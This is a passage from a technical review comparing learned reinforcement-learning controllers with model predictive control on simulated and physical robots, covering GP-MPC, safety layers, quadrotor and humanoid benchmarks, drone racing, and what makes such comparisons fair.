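*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons, testing 17 robust and safe RL algorithms under 273 combinations of disturbances. Like the 2020 suite, it includes delays in the control loop, conditions that change over time and several faults at once. Robust algorithms did better than standard ones on average, but both groups deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. Algorithms designed for a particular disturbance, such as noisy observations, were not reliably the best at handling it. Researchers have many more remedies to choose from than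 in 2020, but they still have to test each one against the faults they expect.

The Real-World RL suite runs entirely in simulation. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) groups it with RRLS and safe-control-gym as suites that imitate some real-world difficulties in virtual environments without addressing real problems directly. In the Real-World RL suite, delays are whole numbers of steps and dropped sensors always read zero, which makes experiments easy to repeat. To find out whether a policy will work on a particular robot, an engineer has to measure that robot's delays and sensor faults first, then set the simulator to match.

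## Learned controllers and model predictive control on the same tasks

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran only reinforcement learning (RL) agents on their faulty robots, so we can't tell from their scores whether a model-based controller would have performed better. Safe-control-gym runs both kinds of controller, and Yuan and colleagues used it to plot the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), GP-MPC, and the RL algorithms PPO and SAC on the same axes. GP-MPC needed far less training data than PPO or SAC, mostly because it started from a physics model.

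### The optimisation inside MPC

At control step $k$, model predictive control (MPC) takes the measured state $x(k)$ and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \ell_N(x_N)+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_i,u_i)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=x(k),\qquad x_{i+1}=\hat f(x_i,u_i),\qquad c^j(x_i,u_i)\le 0$$

The horizon $N$ is the number of steps the solver plans ahead. On these tasks, $\ell$ is the weighted squared error in states and commands, and $\ell_N$ is a cost on the last predicted state. The controller's model is $\hat f$, which may differ from the plant, and the $c^j$ are the limits.

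A short prediction horizon can lead the robot into an unrecoverable state. A drone climbing towards its ceiling at 2 metres per second needs about 0.2 seconds to stop. If the horizon covers only 0.1 seconds, the solver can find a plan that satisfies every constraint within that time but leaves the drone too close to the ceiling to stop.

Safe-control-gym includes a linear and a nonlinear version. Linear MPC replaces the model with

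$$x_{i+1}\approx x^{\text{ref}}+A\,(x_i-x^{\text{ref}})+B\,(u_i-u^{\text{ref}})$$

where $A$ and $B$ contain the derivatives of $\hat f$ at an operating point such as hovering. With a quadratic cost and linear limits, the problem becomes a convex quadratic program, which has no local minima that could trap the solver. The price is the lift that a linear model leaves out when the two-dimensional quadrotor tilts. At 30 degrees and hover thrust, the drone accelerates downwards at 1.3 m/s², but the model predicts no vertical acceleration at all. After half a second, the drone is 16 centimetres lower than predicted.

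Nonlinear MPC keeps the sines and cosines in the model. Its solver typically starts from a guess, approximates the problem near that guess by a quadratic program, solves that program to update the guess, and repeats. This takes longer than solving a single quadratic program, and the result may be only locally optimal.

### How GP-MPC learns the error in its model

GP-MPC adds an unknown function $d$ to the model, $x_{k+1}=\hat f(x_k,u_k)+d(x_k,u_k)+w_k$, and learns it from data. Safe-control-gym follows the version by Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*. Each recorded step $j$ gives one sample of the error, which is the difference between where the robot went and where the model predicted it would go:

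$$y_j = x_{j+1}-\hat f(x_j,u_j)$$

For a new combination of state and command $z$, the Gaussian process then gives a mean and a variance for each component of the error:

$$\mu(z)=\mathbf{k}^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y},\qquad s^2(z)=k(z,z)-\mathbf{k}^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two points are. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ contains the similarities between $z$ and each recorded point, the matrix $K$ contains the similarities among the recorded points, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Near recorded points, the mean approaches the measured errors and the variance is small. Far from them, the variance returns to its full size and the mean returns to zero, so the controller relies on its starting model.

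*A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2024) distinguishes a simpler form of GP-MPC, which uses only the mean to improve predictions, from one that also uses the variance to tighten the constraints. Safe-control-gym does both. The solver carries the uncertainty forward along the horizon, where it usually grows, and obtains a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ for each predicted state. If the original limit is $h^\top x\le b$ and the robot should respect it with probability $p$, the predicted mean state $\bar x_i$ has to satisfy

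$$h^\top \bar x_i \le b-\Phi^{-1}(p)\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma_i h}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose a drone has a two-metre ceiling and should respect it with a probability of 97.7%, which corresponds to two standard deviations. If its predicted height is uncertain by 5 centimetres, the plan must stay below 1.90 metres. Once more data has reduced the uncertainty to 1 centimetre, the plan can go up to 1.98 metres.

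The probability is approximate because the true distribution of future states isn't Gaussian. Hewing and colleagues accept weaker guarantees so that a computer can solve the problem in time. Brunke and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, tube-based MPC, in which the designer assumes a known bound on the model error and tightens the limits enough to allow for any error within that bound. This gives a guarantee at every step, but a generous bound makes the robot overcautious.

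Hewing and colleagues tested GP-MPC on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to pitch up to 30 degrees, return to level and then pitch up to 45 degrees, without falling more than 10 degrees below its target. The controller started with a linear model and no data about the water's nonlinear friction. It kept 30 data points and replaced the oldest every five steps. A linear MPC with the same cost function broke the pitch limit during both upward manoeuvres, while GP-MPC satisfied it much better. The team also ran GP-MPC on miniature race cars at 50 commands per second, where it performed better and more safely than a controller without learning.

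### PPO, SAC and the learned safety layer

PPO and SAC have no $\hat f$, so they have to judge commands by the rewards that followed them.

PPO estimates the advantage $A$ of each command it tried, meaning how much more reward followed than the old policy would collect on average from that state. It then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u\mid x)}$$

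PPO keeps its steps small by limiting its objective. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the objective stops growing once a good command has become 20% more likely than before.

SAC's critic learns $Q(x,u)$, the expected total discounted reward after command $u$ in state $x$. The actor maximises $\mathbb{E}[Q(x,u)-\alpha\log\pi(u\mid x)]$, where the second term is the bonus for randomness, weighted by $\alpha$.

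Since neither objective includes the limits, Yuan and colleagues added a safety layer to PPO, a method by Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. Let $c(x)$ be a quantity that must stay below $C$, such as the drone's height. A neural network $g$ learns how strongly each command affects it in one step:

$$c(x_{k+1})\approx c(x_k)+g(x_k)^\top u_k$$

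The layer then finds the command closest to the policy's choice $u$ that should keep the quantity within its limit. If at most one limit matters at a time, the answer is

$$u^*=u-\left[\frac{g^\top u+c-C}{g^\top g}\right]^+ g$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative values with zero, so a safe command passes through unchanged. Suppose a drone is 10 centimetres below its ceiling, and one unit of its two commands raises it by 4 and 2 centimetres respectively. If the policy commands 3 and 2, the predicted rise is 16 centimetres. The layer changes the commands to 1.8 and 1.4, which gives exactly 10. It reduces the more influential command by twice as much.

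Dalal and colleagues report that an RL agent with this layer never violated its constraints while learning simulated tasks. But they first trained $g$ on 1,000 trials of random commands per task, each ending at a time limit or a constraint violation. On a physical robot, such trials could cause the damage the layer is meant to prevent, though an engineer who already has suitable logs could train $g$ on those instead.

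The layer also predicts only one step ahead. At 50 commands a second, the drone climbs about 4 centimetres in one step but needs 20 centimetres to stop, so without a safety margin the layer would react too late. Dalal and colleagues add a small margin for inertia and restrict the method to systems where correcting one or a few commands is enough.

### Tracking error and training data

Yuan and colleagues compared the controllers on two tasks, balancing the cart-pole and flying the two-dimensional quadrotor around a circle with a radius of one metre. One LQR had the true physical parameters. A second LQR and GP-MPC started from a model whose parameters were "overestimated by 150%". Taken literally, this means 2.5 times the true values, but Brunke and colleagues used 150% of the true values in their related experiment.

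All the controllers balanced the pole and followed the circle, though not equally well. On the cart-pole, GP-MPC closely matched the motion of the LQR that had the true parameters, so it had learned to compensate for its inaccurate model. On the quadrotor, the LQR made relatively large errors because its linear model is inaccurate when the drone tilts. PPO and SAC followed the circle with slow oscillations, which Yuan and colleagues tentatively attribute to training on random data and the lack of explicit planning.

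The error fell as each learner collected more data. It was computed over all four states for the cart-pole, but only over position for the quadrotor. PPO and SAC needed around 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match untrained GP-MPC. GP-MPC reached its own best performance with at most about a tenth of the data the RL algorithms needed. With enough data, PPO and SAC did about as well as GP-MPC on the cart-pole, and PPO also did so on the quadrotor.

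The head start of 1,000 seconds comes from having equations and a solver, not from learning, because an untrained GP-MPC is an MPC controller with a wrong model. Even the badly wrong model was useful, since the LQR that used it also balanced the pole. Overestimated masses change how hard a controller pushes, but the equations still give the right direction. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the data advantage largely to "knowing a reasonable *a priori* model". A fairer test of learning alone would give RL the same equations, for example by training a policy in a simulator built from them before it collects any data on the plant.

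The data advantage matters more on hardware than in simulation. Safe-control-gym can simulate a thousand seconds in roughly two minutes or less, but collecting the same amount of data on hardware would take about 17 minutes of flying with an unfinished policy.

Yuan and colleagues also did not tune the algorithms thoroughly. They note that a larger batch size makes PPO's learning more stable, especially on the quadrotor, so better settings might narrow the gap. Tuning alone is unlikely to remove it, because the RL algorithms would still have to learn the physics from data.

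### Time outside the limits, and an impossible path

In a second experiment on the cart-pole, Yuan and colleagues measured the fraction of time each controller spent violating its constraints. GP-MPC and a learned barrier filter, which uses a model to correct a controller's commands, reduced violations with far fewer training examples than PPO with a safety layer. After training, all three violated the constraints about equally often. Plain PPO also improved, but it still violated them more often than GP-MPC or the barrier filter.

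Plain PPO probably improved because a cart that balances its pole near the target usually stays within its limits. To separate performance from safety, Yuan and colleagues gave the quadrotor a path partly outside its limits, so that no controller could follow it exactly without violating them.

If a drone is given a circular path with a radius of one metre but must stay within 0.8 metres of the centre horizontally, it has to be at least 20 centimetres off the path at the sides of the circle. MPC resolves this conflict clearly, because deviation from the path is a term in the cost function and the limit is a constraint. The solver plans a flight along the inside of the limit until the path comes back within reach, even though this increases the cost function.

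An MPC plan works only if its predictions are accurate. Linear MPC had the same constraints as GP-MPC but violated them more often because its parameters were overestimated. GP-MPC, which had learned the model error, stayed within the limits and followed the path as closely as they allowed. PPO with a safety layer reduced violations but had difficulty tracking the path while satisfying all the constraints. Its reward still encouraged following the forbidden part of the path, so near the limit the policy pushed towards the constraint while the layer pushed back.

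### Where MPC should lose

The cart-pole and the two-dimensional quadrotor suit MPC well because they have only four and six states respectively, their equations are smooth, and the full state is measured at every step.

MPC loses its advantage when nobody can write a usable model. In the comparisons Schulte and colleagues collected, RL overtook MPC once the model error was large enough. GP-MPC can tolerate more model error before RL overtakes it, but it needs data from the region where the robot will operate, and the computation needed for its variance grows with the square of the number of data points. Hewing and colleagues had to approximate the Gaussian process with a small set of points to run it every 20 milliseconds.

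In *Residual MPC*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an MPC that plans a humanoid's walking with a fixed schedule of when each foot touches down. On uneven ground, a foot lands earlier or later than scheduled, so the predicted forces are wrong, and in their simulations the controller failed almost immediately.

Learned policies also have an advantage on tasks with camera input, because an RL policy can take images directly. MPC starts its predictions from the state $x(k)$, so a separate system must first extract positions and velocities from the images. Safe-control-gym leaves out vision, so it can't measure this difference.

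MPC should also struggle on a slow computer, though how much depends on the size of the problem. Jeon and colleagues could solve their humanoid's problem 200 to 300 times per second on a single processor thread, after limiting the solver to one quadratic approximation per step. That is fast enough for their robot but leaves little time for a more detailed model. For a single robot joint with a simple model, a solver can finish in microseconds.

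### MPC and RL on a walking robot

*Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control* (Akki and Chen, 2025) compares the two approaches on a Unitree Go1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, simulated in MuJoCo. Each controller had to make the robot walk in a straight line at 0.5 metres per second. The reinforcement learning policy was trained with PPO for a million time steps. The model predictive controller generated many random command sequences, simulated each one, and used the best.

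The RL policy recovered about 0.25 seconds sooner than MPC when a force of 150 newtons pushed the robot forwards for 0.2 seconds. It recovered 0.33 seconds sooner from a sideways push, but 0.3 seconds later from a backward one. Akki and Chen then increased the force until the robot's body touched the ground.

| Direction of push | RL: limit (newtons) | MPC: limit (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 520 | 260 |
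| Backwards | 950 | 330 |
| Sideways (positive) | 210 | 290 |
| Sideways (negative) | 250 | 340 |

RL withstood stronger pushes along the direction of travel, while MPC withstood stronger pushes from the side. Akki and Chen attribute MPC's advantage against sideways pushes partly to its spreading the effort over all three joints of each leg, whereas the RL policy relied heavily on the knee. RL also used less energy, with a cost of transport (energy divided by weight and distance) of 1.77, compared with 2.99 for MPC. Only MPC could get the robot walking again after a fall.

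The largest forces seem unrealistic. A push of 950 newtons is eight times the robot's weight. If it lasted 0.2 seconds, it would throw a free body of the robot's mass backwards at almost 16 metres per second, and a real Go1 would probably not survive it.

MPC also had a perfect model in this comparison, because it planned with MuJoCo, the same engine that simulated the robot. RL still performed better on several measures, so a good model doesn't guarantee that MPC will outperform RL. Random sampling may have found mediocre plans, and a different solver or cost function could change the result. Akki and Chen tested only the RL policy on slippery and uneven ground, where it walked more slowly and less steadily. These tests show that the policy generalised poorly, but they don't show whether MPC would have done better.

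### Combining MPC and RL

Several recent methods use both. Jeon and colleagues let a learned policy correct an MPC while the robot walks, by adding the two sets of joint torques:

$$\tau=\tau_{\text{MPC}}+\lambda\,\tau_{\text{policy}},\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

At the start of training, the robot already walks roughly as well as it does under MPC alone, so the policy doesn't have to learn walking from scratch. In simulation, combining the policy with MPC extended the range of speeds that the MIT Humanoid could follow by about 78% forwards and backwards, 12% sideways and 9% in turning, compared with MPC alone. The robot also walked over uneven ground after training only on flat ground, and the policy learned to keep the robot's knees from colliding, which no constraint in the MPC prevented.

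A policy trained without MPC reached a similar range of speeds, but it did so by making the robot vibrate its ankles rapidly and glide across the floor. This gait exploits the simulated contact physics and would be unlikely to work on the real robot. Adding MPC made the gait more realistic with the same rewards, but training took three to four hours instead of about 30 minutes. Jeon and colleagues used the combined controller to make the physical humanoid walk forwards, walk sideways and turn, but avoided tests that might damage it.

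*Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses MPC only during training. A simplified MPC predicts how the humanoid's centre of mass, momentum and foot forces should develop, and the policy is rewarded for staying close to those predictions. The trained policy runs without a solver, so the robot avoids the computation MPC would require.

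In simulation, this guidance reduced the typical error in forward speed from 0.161 to 0.128 metres per second, and in sideways speed from 0.157 to 0.133. It did not improve turning. The guided policy met one MPC constraint 92% of the time, compared with 57% for plain RL. This constraint stops a foot from tipping about one of its axes. The policy can still break the MPC's constraints because they affect it only through the reward. It recovered from stronger pushes than plain RL in seven of eight directions. In the eighth, the paper gives the strongest push it recovered from as 100 newtons in one place and 250 in another, compared with 125 for plain RL.

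Planning further ahead or updating the MPC more than ten times a second did not consistently help. Li and colleagues also tested the method on a physical humanoid, which pushed a loaded cart of 290 kilograms, more than eight times the robot's mass. Because the cart rolled, pushing it took only about 180 newtons of force. The hardware trials show that the policy transfers, but its advantage over plain RL was measured in simulation.

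*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) divides control of Sony's table-tennis robot between an RL policy and an optimiser. Every 32 milliseconds, the policy chooses a target position and velocity for each of the arm's eight joints, and the optimiser plans a path to each target within limits on position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. An ordinary policy would often choose targets that the joints can't reach in time. This method maps every policy output to a reachable target, so the optimiser always has a solution.

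The plan must also end in a state from which the joint can stay within its limits indefinitely. As long as the joint follows the plan, this avoids the short-horizon problem that the drone had under its ceiling. The mapping and optimisation together took about 25 microseconds per joint on average, or 0.2 milliseconds for all eight joints in sequence.

In simulation, Richter and colleagues compared their method with four other ways of passing targets from SAC to the joints, training five policies with each. Policies trained with their method learned fastest and reached the highest final reward. They also deployed the method on the physical robot, which has beaten professional-level players in matches under official rules. The policy handles strategy, which would be hard to write as a cost function, while the optimiser handles the joint limits, for which a simple model is accurate enough.

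## What makes a comparison between controllers fair

In safe-control-gym's comparison, GP-MPC started from a physics model, PPO and SAC learned from scratch, and Yuan and colleagues did little tuning. Conditions like these can determine which controller performs best. Two quadrotor simulation studies measured the effect of such conditions by changing them and rerunning the same types of controller.

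### A geometric controller on equal terms

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning (RL) with geometric control, a standard model-based method for quadrotors. Because a quadrotor has to tilt to move sideways, a geometric controller works in two stages. It first computes the push per kilogram that the drone needs:

$$a = -K_p\,(p - p_d) - K_v\,(v - v_d) + g\,e_3 + \ddot{p}_d$$

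Here $p$ and $v$ are the drone's position and velocity, $p_d$ and $v_d$ are the desired ones, $K_p$ and $K_v$ are gains, and $g\,e_3$ cancels gravity. The direction of $a$ determines how the drone should tilt. A second loop of the same form turns the drone to that attitude. It treats the attitude error as a single rotation instead of three separate angles, hence the name "geometric". The controller doesn't solve an optimisation problem in flight, so it is fast, but unlike model predictive control (MPC), it can't plan around limits.

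The feedforward term $\ddot{p}_d$ is the acceleration of the path itself. Without it, the drone gets the push it needs to turn only after it has drifted off its target. For example, with gains of 4 per second squared and 4 per second, and a target moving around a circle of one metre radius at 2 metres per second, the drone would stay half a metre away from its target even if it could tilt instantly. The full controller also uses higher derivatives of the path, because these determine how fast the drone has to rotate.

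Kunapuli and colleagues found three ways earlier papers had favoured RL. Researchers trained the RL policy on the objective used for scoring, but tuned the geometric controller by hand until it seemed good enough. Some trained the policy on the kind of path used in the test, while the geometric controller kept gains chosen for hovering. Some also gave the policy the next stretch of the path and left out the geometric controller's feedforward terms. Their survey covers four RL papers with a geometric baseline, and none of the four tuned that baseline for the test objective or on moving paths. But in three of them, the RL policy also trained without moving paths or knowledge of the coming path, so only the objective was unequal.

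The same problem affects comparisons with MPC. In *TACO*, Yin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to fly circles, with the circle's radius and speed in its reward. The policy held the commanded speed better than a linear MPC in all eight conditions they list, and held the radius better in seven. They don't describe how they tuned the MPC, so the result doesn't show how well the MPC could have done. The MPC was also more likely to crash when it went straight from hovering into a circle. Yin and colleagues attribute the policy's smoother starts to training from random initial states, which had no equivalent for the MPC.

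To remove the inequalities, Kunapuli and colleagues used an automatic search to tune the geometric controller's eight gains for the same reward that PPO trained on. They tuned and trained the two controllers on the same random looping paths and gave both the next ten points of the path. The table gives the position RMSE in metres for a simulated quadrotor that had to follow the path with the tip of its rigid arm.

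| Condition | Geometric controller | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Equal terms | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Gains chosen by hand | 0.167 | not feasible |
| Tuned or trained on hovering only | 0.153 | 0.172 |
| No knowledge of the coming path | 0.318 | 0.406 |
| Integral action instead of feedforward | 0.350 | not applicable |

Knowledge of the path affected the comparison most. If only the RL policy had received it, the RL error would have been 0.117 metres and the geometric controller's 0.318, making RL look almost three times as accurate. Hand tuning distorted the comparison less. When both controllers were prepared using only hovering, the geometric controller was more accurate.

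In 1,000 trials on equal terms with a plain quadrotor, RL had an RMSE of 0.119 metres and the geometric controller had 0.158. RL recovered faster from the displacement at the start of each trial, but it kept a small constant offset, while the geometric controller's error shrank to zero. Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the geometric controller does better on the reward, but their figures support this only for the drone with the arm, where it scored 13.8 out of 15 and RL scored 13.6. On the plain quadrotor, RL scored 14.2 and the geometric controller scored 13.4.

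RMSE combines error during recovery with error after the robot settles, so the length of a trial can change how controllers rank. Suppose controller A is half a metre off for half a second and then stays 5 centimetres off, while controller B is half a metre off for a full second and then has no error. Over 10 seconds, A's RMSE is 12 centimetres and B's is 16. Over 100 seconds, A's is 6 centimetres and B's is 5.

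Fast recovery determines success in some tasks. Kunapuli and colleagues had the drone with the arm catch thrown balls. When it had 0.79 seconds to reach the ball, RL caught 65% and the geometric controller 30%. With 1.53 seconds the figures were 100% and 49%, and with 1.99 seconds they were 99% and 97%. To test whether the geometric controller missed because it observes the drone's centre of mass instead of the tip of the arm, they trained another RL policy with the same restricted view. It still caught 72% at the shortest time. They suspect that the geometric controller's two-stage structure limits very quick movements.

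In all these trials, the simulated motors delivered thrust instantly. Kunapuli and colleagues then added motor lag and limits on motor speed. An RL policy trained on the simpler physics scored 2.9 out of 15, with an average error of 86 centimetres, while a geometric controller tuned on the same physics scored 12.7. The policy had probably learned to switch thrust between extremes, which real motors can't follow. Training with the motor model raised RL's score to 13.1, slightly ahead of the geometric controller again. A benchmark without motor lag would not have shown the largest difference between the two methods. RL also performed better under random errors in mass, inertia and thrust, since domain randomisation helps little when a controller has only eight gains to adjust.

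### How tuning moved a controller from last to first

Unequal tuning can also distort a comparison in which none of the controllers are learned. In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026) ran 2,018 simulated episodes with conventional controllers, mainly PID, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), linear MPC and sliding-mode control. Their simulated quadrotor included motor lag.

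Sliding-mode control combines the position error $e$ and its rate of change into one quantity:

$$s = \dot{e} + \Lambda e$$

If $s$ is zero, the error dies away by itself, so the controller pushes $s$ towards zero. A gain sets the maximum push. In the textbook version, the push is always at its maximum and changes direction whenever $s$ changes sign, which makes the motors chatter. Dao and colleagues used a version that pushes more gently when $s$ is small.

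Each controller had twelve candidate settings, including its default. Dao and colleagues tried every candidate on two practice flights, ran the best three on one more flight, and kept the winner. They then flew the default and tuned versions through 50 figure-of-eight test flights. Mass, inertia and thrust varied at random, and an outside force pushed the drone for six seconds. Because they had seen these test conditions while developing the benchmark, they later repeated the test under 50 new ones. The table gives the average RMSE in metres.

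| Controller | Default | Tuned | Default, fresh trials | Tuned, fresh trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.372 | 0.226 | 0.385 | 0.231 |
| LQR | 0.300 | 0.238 | 0.295 | 0.235 |
| Sliding-mode control | 1.105 | 0.115 | 1.096 | 0.128 |
| Linear MPC | 0.396 | 0.377 | 0.385 | 0.370 |

Tuning moved sliding-mode control from last place to first. Most of the reordering comes from its poor default setting, with which it also lost control in two of the fresh flights. Otherwise, only PID and LQR changed places, and they were about a centimetre apart after tuning. Giving every controller 48 candidate settings instead of 12 didn't change the order.

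But the tuning was still unequal, even with the same number of candidates for each controller. The search covered 0.6 to 1.8 times the default value for most parameters, whereas for the gain that caps sliding-mode control's vertical push it covered 1.5 to 4.5 m/s², up to 2.5 times the default. When Dao and colleagues restricted this gain to the common range, the tuned controller's error on the fresh trials rose to 0.228 metres, about the same as PID's. On the original trials it still led, with an error of 0.125 metres.

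A short calculation suggests why one gain mattered so much. A drone that gets only 75% of the expected thrust per kilogram needs an extra command of about 3.3 m/s² to stay level. The search over the wide range found a gain of 4.0, which is enough, but the search over the common range found only 2.9. With that gain, the drone would sink steadily and its error would grow until the end of the flight. A few such flights can determine the average error over 50 flights.

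### What the MPC was allowed to know

MPC came last after tuning, but it had planned half a second ahead as if the moving target were standing still. Dao and colleagues withheld the future path from MPC because the other controllers didn't receive it either. This treats the controllers equally in one sense, but it removes MPC's main strength. Preview, which gives the solver the upcoming targets, cut the error from 0.169 to 0.003 metres when the drone had to move smoothly from one point to another. On the fresh figure-eight trials, it cut the tuned controller's error from 0.370 to 0.268 metres.

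Even with preview, MPC still performed worse than the other three controllers. PID's integral action and sliding-mode control both counteract a steady outside force, and this MPC had no equivalent. LQR had none either and still did better, so Dao and colleagues also suspect the limits they set on how quickly the MPC could change its commands. They also tested a geometric controller, which reached 0.341 metres after tuning. It had no integral action and assumed a desired rotation rate of zero, so it lacked some of the feedforward that Kunapuli and colleagues consider essential. A different implementation of MPC or geometric control could rank differently.

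### When the solver fails or finishes late

When an MPC solver finds no acceptable solution, a fallback rule has to supply the robot's command. Dao and colleagues used LQR as the fallback, and it took over in 9.6% of the control steps in the original test flights of the tuned MPC. The score listed under MPC therefore partly reflects LQR's performance. The fallback also made the motor commands far rougher, because it didn't have to respect the MPC's limits on how fast commands could change. With preview, the solver never needed the fallback on the figure-eight flights.

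To test the fallback under stress, Dao and colleagues made the target jump by 2.9 metres. They compared the plain LQR fallback with one restricted by the MPC's limits on command changes. With normal motors, all four MPC variants using the plain fallback completed the flight, and none of the four using the limited one did. When the motors were weakened until they could lift only 10% more than the drone's weight, every variant with the plain fallback failed and one with the limited fallback completed the flight. These are single runs close to the edge of stability, so they don't show which fallback is better in general. But a comparison should report which fallback it used, because the choice can change whether a controller completes the flight.

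A controller can also find a correct solution too late. The MPC had 20 milliseconds per step, and the simulator had been applying each command as if computing it took no time. Dao and colleagues measured the actual times on a desktop computer. Most steps took about 2 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile ranged from 32 to 102 milliseconds across variants. They then replayed the measured delays in the simulator. If a command took longer than 20 milliseconds, the simulator discarded it and the drone kept following the previous one.

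Four variants with normal motors had survived the jump when commands arrived instantly. With the desktop's delays, three of them lost control. With delays measured on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer that a drone could carry, all four did. In one of the desktop failures, only 13 of the 178 commands before the failure were late. Both the number of late commands and their timing matter. The variant that survived on the desktop and failed on the Pi had almost the same share of late commands on both, about 1.5%, but on the Pi they came just after the jump.

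The Pi was only slightly slower in a typical step. The problem was a few steps in which the solver ran to its limit of 4,000 iterations, which took about 119 milliseconds. When Dao and colleagues lowered the limit to 100, no command was late, all four variants completed the flight in each of three repeats, and the error was slightly lower than without the cap. With a limit of 400, one variant still failed in two of three repeats. The test covers a single manoeuvre, and the delays weren't adjusted for the changes they caused in the flight. Still, a controller that would crash with delayed commands can have an acceptable error when commands are instant.

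### The same dispute on a racing drone

The best-known comparison on hardware comes from drone racing. For *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) flew a quadrotor through seven gates with three controllers. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight beforehand, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to follow it point by point on a fixed schedule. Contouring control is a form of MPC that follows a path but chooses its own timing, trading progress along the path against distance from it. The third controller was an RL policy trained with PPO, whose reward at each step was

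$$r_k = \lVert g_k - p_{k-1} \rVert - \lVert g_k - p_k \rVert - b\,\lVert \omega_k \rVert$$

where $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p$ is the drone's position and $\omega$ its rotation rate. The policy earns reward for every centimetre it gets closer to the gate and pays a small penalty for spinning. It also pays for collisions. There is no path or schedule to follow. Each cell of the table gives the average lap time and the success rate.

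| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Detailed simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Song and colleagues asked whether RL won because it optimises better or because it optimises a better objective. They first trained an RL policy on the tracking MPC's cost function. It followed the trajectory less closely than the MPC did, and both failed in the detailed simulator, so RL was not the better optimiser. They then trained two RL policies without domain randomisation, one to track the trajectory and one to make progress towards the gates. Only the gate-progress policy got through all the gates in the detailed simulator.

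They argue that a schedule becomes harmful once the drone falls behind it. The fastest trajectory uses all the available thrust, leaving none for catching up, so the controller steers toward points the drone can't reach, and the drone cuts corners and hits the gates. A policy rewarded for progress can continue from wherever the drone is.

The experiment separates the effect of the objective from that of the optimiser well, but the lap times in the table also reflect other differences. The RL policy trained with random drag and thrust and with the real drone's measured delay, while an expert tuned contouring control by hand at the track. Earlier researchers also got trajectory tracking to complete every lap on this track, at 6.12 seconds per lap, by planning with less thrust than the drone could deliver. That slower controller is the better choice if avoiding a crash matters more than saving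 a second.

Model-based control then caught up with RL. In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) improved contouring control on the same track by adding a tunnel around the path that narrows at the gates. The controller could leave the path as long as it stayed inside the tunnel. They also added a model of aerodynamic forces learned from flight data, and tuned the controller automatically over 600 simulated runs. On the real drone, it averaged 5.38 seconds per lap and never crashed in ten runs of three laps. In the earlier test, RL had a lap time of 5.35 seconds and a success rate of 85%.

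The tunnel seems to account for most of the improvement. With the tunnel and automatic tuning but no learned forces, the drone flew laps of 5.41 seconds, again without a crash. With automatic tuning alone, the older contouring controller took 5.67 seconds and succeeded only 59% of the time. This fits Song and colleagues' view that a poorly chosen objective had limited MPC's performance, but it also shows that engineers can reformulate the problem and keep MPC. Krinner and colleagues admit that doing so took considerable engineering effort compared with RL. Their proof that the drone stays inside the tunnel assumes a hard limit, but in practice they used a steep penalty so that the solver would always have a solution.

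Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, gave RL's gate-progress objective to a model-based controller. This objective jumps when the target switches to the next gate, which is a problem for ordinary MPC solvers because they need derivatives. The researchers instead used a method that simulates thousands of random variations of the last plan and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better on the objective. This let them compare objectives with the same solver and the same drone model. In simulation, contouring was faster than gate progress on two of three tracks. On a real drone flying a small circular track, gate progress was faster, at 6.56 seconds against 7.13.

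Contouring with a conventional solver beat both, at 5.84 seconds. The sampling method had been the faster of the two solvers on a desktop graphics card, but the drone's own computer could handle only 2,048 samples per step instead of 8,192, so the choice of computer affected the solvers' ranking. Zhao and colleagues had computed an optimal time of 6.33 seconds, which can't be a true lower limit for their flights because 5.84 is less. They also report that gate progress passed closest to the gates, which lap times don't measure.

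### Comparing safety, and a checklist

The two simulation studies are mostly about tracking. Kunapuli and colleagues set no limits on where the drone could go. Dao and colleagues stopped a flight when the drone tilted by more than 69 degrees or was more than 10 metres off course, but they chose these thresholds to detect a loss of control, not as safety limits. The racing results are closer to a safety score because a collision with a gate counts as a failure.

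A fair comparison of safety also has to consider whether each controller is given the safety limits, which plain PPO is not. A policy with no information about a wall will look unsafe, much as a geometric controller looks inaccurate when it isn't given the upcoming path.

For a reader judging a comparison, or a researcher planning one, the evidence suggests these checks:

- Every controller is tuned or trained for the objective that decides the ranking, on the kind of task used in the test.
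- The tuning effort is comparable, and the paper gives the ranges searched as well as the number of settings tried.
- Each controller receives the coming path and the limits in a form it can use.
- The simulator includes motor lag and delays during training and tuning, not only in the final test.
- The final test uses fresh trials that played no part in development.
- Crashes and constraint violations appear beside the average error, and recovery appears separately from accuracy at rest.
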